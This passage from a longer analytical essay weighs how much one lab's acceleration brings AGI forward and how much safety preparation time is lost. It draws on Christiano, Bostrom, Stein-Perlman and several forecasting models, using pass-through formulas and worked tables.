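### Can a month still change the outcome?

Scarcity makes a month valuable only if somebody can do something decisive with it. Let $F(T)$ be the probability that $T$ months of preparation are enough to prevent a takeover. If AGI is $T$ months away, losing one month raises takeover risk by

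$$F(T) - F(T-1)$$

This is the chance that preparation would have succeeded in the final month but not before. It can be large on a short timeline, but it can also be zero. The table gives four hypothetical views of how much preparation alignment needs, on the assumption that too little preparation always leads to takeover.

| Preparation needed | Added risk from losing a month, AGI in 18 months | Added risk from losing a month, AGI in ten years |
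|---|---|---|
| None beyond present methods | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 3 years, all lengths equally likely | 2.8 points | 0 |
| 5 to 15 years, all lengths equally likely | 0 | 0.8 points |
| More than 20 years | 0 | 0 |

Only the second row supports the friend's view. In the third row, a month matters on the long timeline but has no value on the short one, because eighteen months would not be enough anyway.

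Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, would probably choose the last row. As Carlsmith describes their view, people at today's level of intelligence cannot solve alignment, so humanity should first find ways to make some people much smarter and let them solve it. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people, and wait for them to do the research.

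Yudkowsky and Soares still care about speed because they want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. They value each month before AGI because governments might agree to that ban during it, turning eighteen months of remaining time into decades. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, though he doubts that an international ban could last for decades, because research into better algorithms is so hard to police. So even if alignment needs far more time than anyone has, reaching AGI a month sooner removes whatever chance there was of an agreement in that month.

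Others would choose the first row, perhaps because today's systems learn from human writing rather than only by winning strategy games such as StarCraft, a contrast Forethought draws. If present methods are already good enough, more preparation helps little, and a long delay could even allow a less safe kind of AI to replace today's.

If the risk is already low, arriving sooner may be a benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might save most of those who would die later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models how long people alive today should wait for a safer operation. When the initial risk is low, they should usually go ahead at once. Very fast safety progress also favours a short wait, because the risk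 soon falls, and very slow progress favours one because waiting achieves so little. The longest waits come in between, where progress is fairly slow but still worth having. (If the risk is extremely high and progress is negligible, the model recommends never going ahead.)

In a simplified version, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, safety research removes a tenth of that risk each year, and 2.5 percent of people die each year from other causes. Waiting a year reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, but the 2.5 percent who die that year lose an 80 percent chance of a much longer life, which is an equal loss. Once the risk falls below 20 percent, waiting longer does more harm than good. Carlsmith thinks 2.5 percent is too high and uses 0.75 percent, which lowers the stopping point to about 7 percent. He also objects to leaving out future generations, as Bostrom deliberately does.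 Counting them lowers the stopping point much further, because the main harm from waiting is then the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1 percent a year.

The researcher doesn't know which row of the table is true. If she gives each a 25% chance, the two objections get half the probability between them, but losing a month still adds more risk when AGI is eighteen months away (about 0.7 points) than when it is ten years away (0.2 points). Losing a month would add more risk on the ten-year timeline only if she thought alignment was more than three times as likely to need five to fifteen years as to need up to three.

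## The view that it depends on which months are lost

People on both sides usually count only the days that an acceleration removes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, so he also counts the days regained. If those days are regained shortly before AGI, when alignment research is more useful, an acceleration could do much less harm than it seems to, or even some good.

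His reason is that AI progress depends partly on things that develop gradually. Companies raise their spending in stages, chips improve year by year, people have to learn the field, and somebody has to build the products. An impressive result can speed up all of these. But if it puts AI a year ahead, it won't put the chips and the people ahead by a full year too, so the labs run short of them sooner and progress slows.

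In 2023 Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI only half a year closer. Suppose AGI is ten years away. The labs skip the first year of progress, but the remaining nine years of progress take nine and a half. Safety researchers lose a year with weaker systems and gain half a year with stronger ones. They break even if a year with stronger systems is worth twice as much to them.

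He thought later time was worth much more because safety attracts more money and people as the danger gets closer, and because the research improves once there are powerful systems to study. He guessed that most safety work done in 2023 was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller.

He also applied the idea to the past. If someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010, he thought AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. That progress would have taken eight years instead of three, which would have halved the ten-year head start and given the world five more years to respond to the risk. He thought faster progress did good on balance until about GPT-3 and had probably done harm since, though less than people assume when they forget the later slowdown. He added that he was fairly likely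 to change his mind one day and decide that it was still doing good in 2023.

### The exchange rate on a short timeline

Christiano's example works for other numbers too. Let $b$ be the share of the lost time that comes back, and let $v$ be the value of a month that comes back, relative to a month lost now. Then

$$\text{net cost per month lost} = 1 - vb$$

His figures, $b = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, give a cost of zero. If $v$ were 3, the acceleration would be worth half a month to safety. If $v$ were 1, the cost would be $1 - b$, which is the pass-through, the fraction of the acceleration that still brings AGI forward.

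A short timeline makes $b$ smaller. Suppose a new training method will leave the labs short of chips eighteen months from now. If AGI is ten years away, the shortage slows the labs down and some of the lost time comes back, but if AGI is only one year away, the shortage comes too late to delay it.

Short timelines probably also reduce $v$, the value of a later month relative to a month lost today. When AGI is ten years away, a month lost today is a month with systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. When AGI is two years away, the month lost today is already near the end, so a later month has less room to be worth more. The break-even value of $b$, the share of lost time that is later regained, is $1/v$. As $v$ approaches 1, an acceleration is harmless only if nearly all the lost time comes back, but short timelines allow hardly any of it to be regained.

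The next table uses invented numbers. Part of each lost month is regained just before AGI. The amount regained is a tenth of a month for each year left before AGI when the month is lost, up to half a month. A month just before AGI is worth 2 units, and a month ten years earlier is worth 1.

| Time to AGI | Value of a month now | $v$ | $b$ | $1 - vb$ | Net cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
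| Ten years | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four years | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Two years | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| A few months | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is included because the formula measures the loss in present months, which become more valuable as AGI gets closer. An acceleration that does no harm on the ten-year timeline therefore does real harm on the two-year one, because less of the lost time is recovered and the time lost was worth more.

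Christiano himself conceded that if catastrophically risky AI is very soon, "current progress can be significantly net negative". Anyone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 should take that concession seriously. His defense of acceleration is strongest when AGI is far away, so it offers little support to a recruiter who says AGI is two years off.

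The least certain number in the table is $v$ on the shorter timelines. If the last few weeks are worth far more than the months just before them, $v$ could stay high until almost the end. Whether the argument would then succeed depends on what could still restore lost time that late.

### Which kinds of speed come back

Christiano expected the effect to differ between kinds of research. Some ideas are fairly obvious and need no long preparation, such as getting a model to write out its reasoning, or training it on people's ratings of its answers. If the labs had missed these ideas, they would have caught up quickly or skipped straight to better versions, so finding them early removes little lasting delay.

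The researcher's training method might be an idea of this kind, but the coding assistant probably isn't. If its sales persuade investors to pay for chip factories and data centres, it speeds up the slow processes, and the labs will have less to wait for later. The same capability gain could therefore have a high $b$ if it came from a clever method and a $b$ near zero if it came from money.

The people Christiano was answering thought he took the field's direction too much for granted. They regarded the present approach, very large general-purpose language models, as a historical accident that became hard to reverse once GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scale. Many other approaches were possible, and they thought most of the likely alternatives would have been safer. An early result that commits the field to a worse approach does harm that a later slowdown can't undo. This is a good objection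 to Christiano's story about GPT-3 in 2010, but it matters less for a job that starts now, because the field committed to its present approach long ago.

There is also a little evidence about $b$. An analyst at AI Impacts, a group that studies past technological progress to forecast AI, thought Christiano was probably right but had data that pointed the other way. The analyst compared two simple models of progress. In one, a technology follows a trend that depends only on the date, and a big advance is a chance deviation above it. Progress should then look slow until the trend catches up, and $b$ is close to 1. In the other, advances come at random times and add up, so a big one makes every later milestone arrive earlier and $b$ is zero.

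The data, on AI and other technologies, looked more like the second picture, since a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, the value of later time drops out of the formula, and each month lost counts as a full month. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the technologies were also still growing exponentially, so the result may not hold for a field that is starting to run out of easy ideas. The analyst's best guess was a third picture, in which inventors draw from a limited stock of advances and taking one early leaves fewer for later. That would put $b$ between the values from the first two pictures.

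### The overhang argument

If speeding up now slows progress later, then slowing down now should speed it up later. The cause would be an overhang, which is unused potential such as idle computing power or unexploited methods. People worry about overhangs most in connection with takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, because a large overhang might make that period dangerously short.

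Altman, of OpenAI, used this to argue for building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. He expected coordination to be easier on a short timeline, and takeoff to be slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders make the strongest case they can for this view, though neither fully believes it. They grant that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes. When they wrote, there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western and most openly worried about AI risk. Later there might be more labs, in more countries, with a larger overhang of idle computing power to exploit. They also think time during takeoff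 is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to write rules after they have seen a problem. On this view, the leading lab might do well to use up the overhang immediately, even if AGI then comes sooner.

One commenter on their post estimated how much of the time gained by a pause is lost later. If better chips and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress, a six-month halt in AI research still leaves the world with six months of chip improvements, which are worth three months of progress once research resumes, so half of the time gained is lost. Christiano also arrives at one half, by a different argument, and both estimates have the same weakness on a short timeline, because chips need time to improve.

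Another commenter pointed out that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. A third compared the options across two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, and humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving if companies hold back and none if they speed up. In the second, overhangs matter a great deal, and speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. Averaged across both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent if companies speed up and 3 percent if they hold back. But nearly all of that difference comes from the jump from 5 to 50 percent, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

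Readers of Altman's essay also disagreed about what he meant by a compute overhang. One objected that if AGI comes within a few years, companies will still have plenty of room to buy more chips when it arrives, so a short timeline makes the overhang larger. Another took him to mean that if everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop could run AGI, in which case delay makes the overhang larger. The first sense seems at least as important for the speed of takeoff, because it concerns how much computing power people could add just after AGI arrives.

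*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* makes the simpler objection that Altman was trying to expand the supply of chips while arguing for a small overhang. A later update to the post adds that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. A defender could reply that chips in constant use aren't idle. Still, a company can hardly justify hurrying on the grounds that computing power will become too plentiful while it helps expand the supply.

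AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports one analyst's search through several hundred graphs for historical overhangs, meaning cases where an outside event halted a technology, its main inputs kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947 because of the war, and there was little further progress until 1963, when a driver first took it with a jet engine, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to its old trend.

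AI Impacts offers several possible reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and students lose interest in a field while it is banned. AI companies also buy so many of the most advanced chips that a pause in AI would slow chip development too. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible after a pause but shouldn't be the default expectation.

These reasons apply much better to a long government ban than to one lab slowing down slightly. If the careful lab held back for three months, its rivals would keep buying chips, students would keep choosing the field, and most of what the lab had held back would still be there to exploit. So the search is good evidence against the claim that a government pause would backfire through an overhang, but weaker evidence that the effect of a single lab's restraint would last.

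### Saving the slowdown for the end

Even without an overhang, the timing of a slowdown may matter. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* gives reasons why time is worth more in "crunch time", shortly before labs deploy the critical systems. Researchers have stronger models and a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Governments are more likely to be paying attention. And a lab can spend the time making the critical system itself safer, which it cannot do before that system exists. He is unsure how large the difference is, and notes that the field will be more crowded by then.

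He thinks delaying AI now mostly doesn't reduce how much people can delay it later. A law that slows AI today, for example, makes a similar law more likely in the future. The exception is burning a lead, which a lab can do only once, by slowing down while it is ahead of the next lab and using that time for safety.

In 2023 Stein-Perlman applied this to several scenarios. He thought it would be great if all the leading labs slowed down together in crunch time. If they did so straight away, he thought it would be bad, because others would catch up and the leaders could no longer slow things down in crunch time. He also thought it would be bad for one careful lab to slow down straight away on its own, because AGI would arrive only slightly later and the lab would no longer be at the front to influence how it arrived. He opposed a short American moratorium too, since progress would be faster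 for a while after it ended, when time was more valuable, and there would be more leading labs, some of them abroad. A strong global treaty or an equal slowdown for everyone would avoid these problems.

His judgements about slowing down "now" are several years old. If AGI is two years away, crunch time may have already begun, and a lab that plans to slow down later may not get the chance. One reader asked whether anyone had criteria for recognising crunch time. The lack of criteria is a serious gap, because it lets a lab always believe that crunch time hasn't come.

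Bostrom puts numbers on a similar idea in a fuller version of his model, which separates the time until AGI becomes possible from a deliberate pause between that point and its launch. In some of his scenarios, he assumes that safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year before AGI. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help them, so they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months. The rate then falls to 25 percent for the following year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that.

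The best length for the pause then depends on how risky a launch today would be and on how far away AGI is:

| When AGI becomes possible | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

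The pause is usually longer when AGI comes sooner, because researchers have had less time to reduce the risk beforehand. Bostrom also adds safety tests and assumes that those in charge don't know how risky the system is. When AGI is five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. He points out that tests are useful only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

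The model also includes a choice of how fast to reach AGI. Bostrom's advice is to get there quickly and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would otherwise take five years and today's risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If today's risk is 80 percent, however, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

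The first half of that advice depends heavily on the model counting only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom supposes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would give them about 1,400. In the simplest version, launching at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent. The fuller versions discount distant years but also assume that life after AGI is better, so waiting delays that better life, and some people die before it comes. These two reasons to hurry become much weaker if future generations also count, but the reason to pause late does not.

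Many readers disliked the premise. One said that by the same logic, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another noticed that Bostrom treats the risk as the fraction of people who die, so the simplest version of his argument would justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as supporting acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to his readers that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complex view, not as the correct one, and he writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

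His rates of safety progress don't depend on that premise, and they imply a much higher $v$ than Christiano's 2. The first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30 percent of the risk, which is more than the 23 percent that five years of research remove before AGI. Month for month, that time is worth about 23 times as much, and the year after it is worth between five and six times as much. To make up for a month lost before AGI, a pause shorter than 3.6 months would have to last only about 1.3 days longer. A pause that was already longer, but still under sixteen months, would need an extra five or six days. (The rates are assumptions. No one has measured how fast safety research goes once AGI exists.)

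So $v$ may well stay high on a two-year timeline, but the lost time is no longer recovered automatically. In Christiano's argument, shortages of chips and people slow the labs down even if they don't want to slow down. In Bostrom's model, the time is recovered only if somebody who could launch decides to wait. Altman relied on similar decisions in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

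Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to pause, because this needs no regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But when he wrote, he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and he put any lead at a few months. A pause of that length would still fall mostly in the period when he expects safety research to go fastest.

The effect of the researcher's training method therefore depends on who gets the month it saves. If the careful lab keeps the method secret and uses its slightly longer lead for safety work, those few extra days could make up for the lost month. If rivals copy the method and every lab moves forward together, no lab gains a longer lead to make up for it.

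## How forecasters' models turn one lab's push into an earlier date

Christiano guessed that half of a head start would survive until AGI, because chips, budgets and trained people take time to catch up. Forecasters' models express guesses like this as equations. In these models, the effect of a month's head start depends on which inputs grow by themselves and which grow in response to better AI.

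### Forecasts with no place for a push

Some forecasts can't show how one lab's push would change the date. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and extending that trend gives a date for a longer horizon. But time is the only input, so the forecast can't show the effect of a new training method or a lab closing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind AI 2027, lists other factors that a simple extension leaves out, including the help AI gives to AI researchers and any change in the growth of computing power or staff.

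Expert surveys give dates without a model of what leads to them. Someone who answers "2050" may or may not have assumed that the careful labs keep racing. The answers also depend heavily on how the question defines AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics had a median of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Such a survey is too imprecise to detect a shift of a few days.

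### How much of a month's gain survives

To see what other models do with a push, suppose that the speed of AI progress is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x)\,I(t)$$

Here $x$ is the capability AI has reached. The factor $f(x)$ covers whatever depends on that capability, such as the help AI systems give to researchers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The factor $I(t)$ covers outside inputs, which grow with the calendar however good AI is. Chip factories already under construction are an example. If AGI means reaching capability $X$, and this takes $T$ years, then

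$$\int_{x_0}^{X}\frac{dx}{f(x)}=\int_0^T I(t)\,dt$$

The left side is the work still to do, and the right side is the work that gets done before AGI. A discovery worth $m$ months at today's pace removes $m\,I(0)$ from the left side. The time saved comes off the end, when each month supplies $I(T)$, so AGI arrives earlier by

$$\Delta t \approx m\,\frac{I(0)}{I(T)}$$

The pass-through is therefore $I(0)/I(T)$.

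If progress depends only on the capability already reached, $I$ is constant and AGI arrives a full month earlier, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. When progress is speeding up, the capability gap created by a month's lead grows, but the field also covers that gap faster, so the lead is still one month.

If the pace of progress depends only on the date, $I(t)$ is that pace, and the pass-through is today's pace divided by the pace when AGI arrives. A one-month gain today becomes two weeks if the pace doubles by then, or two months if it halves.

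Most models combine the two, and in them a month's gain can shrink even when a graph of past progress looks steady. Suppose $I$, the effect of outside inputs, doubles every year while ideas get harder to find at a matching rate. Capability then rises at a steady pace, but $I$ quadruples in two years, so only about a week of the month's gain remains. The gain shrinks because the early discovery used up an idea that better-equipped researchers would have found quickly.

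### The $eT$ rule and its limits

If $I$ is constant, a sustained speed-up of the whole field by a fraction $e$ (called $g$ earlier) shortens the time left, $T$, by about $eT$. The earlier calculation assumed a steady pace, but the rule holds equally well when AI systems speed up their own development, provided $T$ already accounts for their help.

If outside inputs grow, the saving is smaller:

$$\Delta t \approx eT\cdot\frac{\bar I}{I(T)}$$

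where $\bar I$ is the average of $I$ over the remaining time. The table applies both formulas, on the assumption that the effect of outside inputs grows by the same factor every year.

| Yearly growth in the effect of outside inputs | Month gained now, AGI in 2 years | Month gained now, AGI in 5 years | 1% speed-up, AGI in 2 years | 1% speed-up, AGI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 30 days | 7 days | 18 days |
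| 1.2-fold | 21 days | 12 days | 6 days | 12 days |
| 2.2-fold | 6 days | half a day | 3.6 days | 4.5 days |
| 4-fold | 2 days | under an hour | 2.5 days | 2.6 days |

In every row of the table except the first, more of a one-off gain remains at the end of a short timeline than at the end of a long one. The table also weakens the argument, made in the careful lab's favor, that a short timeline leaves it fewer years to add speed. When outside inputs grow quickly, a sustained speed-up saves almost the same number of days on either timeline, because nearly all of the gain from the early years has faded by the end.

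Both formulas assume that the push doesn't change $I(t)$. If the lab's coding assistant also leads investors to bring all their plans forward by a month, the outside inputs arrive a month early too, and AGI comes the full month sooner. If it leads them to spend more than they would ever have spent, AGI could come more than a month sooner.

### Models of the whole economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which Astral Codex Ten explains at length, includes a "wake-up" date. Before that date, investment in AI grows at roughly its current rate. Afterwards, it grows like munitions spending in wartime. Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, which already looked far too late to the blog's author. In this model, a product that impresses investors makes AGI arrive sooner mainly by bringing the wake-up date forward.

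The rest of the model depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. More of it lets AI do a larger share of jobs, including jobs in AI research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute and the level of automation, and its output helps determine the capital, compute and automation available at the next step. Labour and general productivity follow their own schedules.

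The equations belong to a family that economists use to describe bottlenecks. In a simplified form, with $K$ for the work AI can do and $L$ for the work it can't, output is

$$Y=\left(wK^{\rho}+(1-w)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Davidson set $\rho$ at −0.5. At that value, if both kinds of work start out equal and have equal weight, unlimited AI labour raises output only fourfold, because the other kind of work still limits it.

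Davidson's median date for AI that could do every job was 2043, about three years after AI that could do a fifth of them. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the model's AGI date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In the model, AI's help with research belongs in $f(x)$, but the workforce and investment grow mostly with the calendar, so if a push gains a month, part of that month is later lost.

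Epoch AI built a successor to Davidson's model called GATE, in which investment pays for computing power, better AI automates more work, and automation feeds back into the economy. Much of what Davidson's model scheduled by date therefore depends on AI capability in GATE, which should help a gain last. But GATE also includes costs for expanding computing infrastructure quickly, which delay the chip purchases that an early advance would justify. An optional setting lets the benefits of a company's research spill over to its competitors. This is closer to the researcher's situation than anything in Davidson's model, but the forecast is still for the economy as a whole.

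### A small model with the clock in plain sight

In February, Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has only eight parameters, and its main equation is

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-a}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is computing power and $a$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the number of people on each remaining one. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. As $C$ and $S$ grow, $a$ rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

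Kwa enters $L$ and $C$ as fixed schedules. Until 2029, the number of researchers doubles every year and computing power grows 2.6-fold. With the exponents in the middle of his ranges ($\alpha$ about 0.21 and $\zeta$ about 0.69), these inputs together make research about 2.2 times as productive each year. That is the third row of the table. A training method worth a month today would therefore bring a milestone two years away forward by only about six days. (This is approximate, because computing power also raises $a$ directly.)

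Gains fade this quickly in the model because it assumes labs will have far more chips and people in two years whatever happens now. The model also includes a lot of automation, but automation responds to capability, so it belongs in $f(x)$ and changes the date without changing the pass-through.

Kwa forecasts when more than 99 percent of AI research will be automated, which may happen before AGI. The forecast date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly capability turns into automation, and hardly at all on how much labour counts relative to computing power. The effect of a push depends on the schedules for $L$ and $C$, so two forecasters who both predict 2032 could still disagree about how much one lab's discovery would move the date.

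### The AI Futures Project's model

Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, which has 33 parameters and follows a single AGI project through three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of the project's coding. The larger model starts from METR's trend in time horizons and adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. In the second stage, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI takes over research taste, meaning the choice of directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power for experiments.

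If research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power, and a head start keeps nearly all its value because capability drives progress. Otherwise, the project needs more chips to keep up its pace, and part of the head start's value disappears while it waits for them.

METR found that the forecast date for automating coding can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which sets how the difficulty of each doubling changes. Events in 2026 also overtook the model, including a reported doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic. But that report helps estimate pass-through, because it separates AI's contribution from other causes. If progress doubled, and AI alone made it 1.7 times as fast, the other causes account for a factor of about 1.2. A gain made before the speed-up would then keep up to 85 percent of its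 value. Attributing the whole doubling to outside inputs would give an estimate of 50 percent.

The 85 percent is an upper limit. If ideas got harder to find over the same period, outside inputs must have grown more than 1.2-fold to compensate, and the true pass-through is lower.

### What a slowdown in computing power does

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published the clearest estimates of how much a shortage of computing power would delay AI. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments. Since horizons and computing power had both grown exponentially, they derived

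$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log C}{dt}$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is the total computing power for research and training. The number $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent, and $\lambda/\beta$ does the same job for algorithms and experimental compute. If the growth rate of $C$ halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. Allowing for human researchers makes little difference, since the horizon's growth then falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

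One part of this was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share training methods but differ in size. A single slope relating compute to horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The test covered only two families, and the line flattened a little at the top.

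When they then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. If the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown. If extra computing power also brings diminishing returns, even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years rather than two.

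These dates come from November 2025 and look too late now that progress has sped up. The relationship between growth in computing power and delay is more useful here. Lowering that growth rate by 1 percent delays a milestone by about 1 percent of the remaining time, as in the $eT$ rule. But a slowdown that starts in 2028 hardly changes the forecast of someone who expects AGI in two years.

In this model, a one-off discovery has little lasting effect, because algorithms return to the path set by computing power. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of any departure from that path at several months. If it is six months, a month gained now shrinks to about two days after two years (last row of the table).

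The model deliberately leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Its equation assumes that experiments are the bottleneck, which rules out rapid improvement through software alone, and it is intended to apply only until such improvement begins. Anyone who expects AGI in two years probably thinks this improvement has begun or soon will.

### When AI research feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback has to be before progress keeps accelerating without any growth in chips or staff. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. With $A$ for the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot A$ for the rate at which it improves and $C$ for AI capability, the condition is

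$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the next ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because ideas get harder to find. The product is the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Because these two effects are multiplied, the loop is weak if either effect is weak.

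Their rough estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Raising algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. Given these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

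Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Respondents to a survey of Anthropic's staff thought Claude made them four times as productive. If AI hardly helped in early 2025, productivity rose about 9 percent per point, three fifths of what is needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

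Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, note that Anthropic's own measurements suggested a new and steeper trend, while Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's later report on Anthropic supports the steeper trend, but only for that company.

If a push gains a month, crossing the threshold would make the gap in *capability* grow, but the gap in time would stay at a month or less. The threshold still matters to a push, because if AI soon drives its own progress, AGI is close and outside inputs have little time to grow, so more of the month's gain remains. A lab with the best AI researchers may also be able to raise $e$, because a better model speeds up work on the next one.

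The same figures suggest that this feedback has not yet made gains permanent. If research effort triples every year and algorithms improve only at a steady rate, ideas must be getting harder to find nearly as fast as effort grows. Early gains then fade fast if the labs would have bought the chips and hired the people anyway, but they last if the labs could do so only because their models improved, since that growth belongs in $f(x)$.

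Cunningham and colleagues think it is obvious that better AI already helps an individual company buy more chips. But labs fund most of their spending with money from investors betting on the future, and no one has good estimates of how strongly this funding responds to capability. This makes I(t) and f(x) hard to tell apart in practice, so any pass-through from a fifth to nearly one is defensible on a two-year timeline.

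### Accelerations that run out

Feedback can be strong for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that relies equally on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, perfecting one doesn't reduce the compute the other needs. Some algorithms are also close to a ceiling. Software that uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can at most double that efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the researcher's training method is low-hanging fruit, an agent at a rival lab might find it within months, and her early discovery would save little time.

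AI might also speed up research that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at everything else people do. A push could then bring a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by a month and AGI by much less. AGI could instead move forward by more than the Superhuman AI Researcher if the automated researchers discover a method that lets models learn quickly in unfamiliar settings. Forecasts of automated AI research therefore can't simply replace forecasts of AGI in calculating $\Delta t$.

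### One lab in a model of the whole field

None of the models so far can show how much one lab adds to the pace. Davidson's model and GATE cover the economy, and Kwa's has one schedule for staff and another for computing power. The AI Futures Project's model follows a single project, but it doesn't include rivals that copy that project or would replace it. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's computing power to forecast OpenAI's models, which gives little indication of when AGI would arrive if another lab were ahead.

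Forecasters' models can only convert a change in the field's speed into a change of date, so the change in speed has to come from another source. In the example of five equal labs, an assumed slowdown of 4 percent delayed AGI by 30 days on a two-year timeline. If outside inputs grow as they do in Kwa's model, the same slowdown would delay AGI by only about 15 days.

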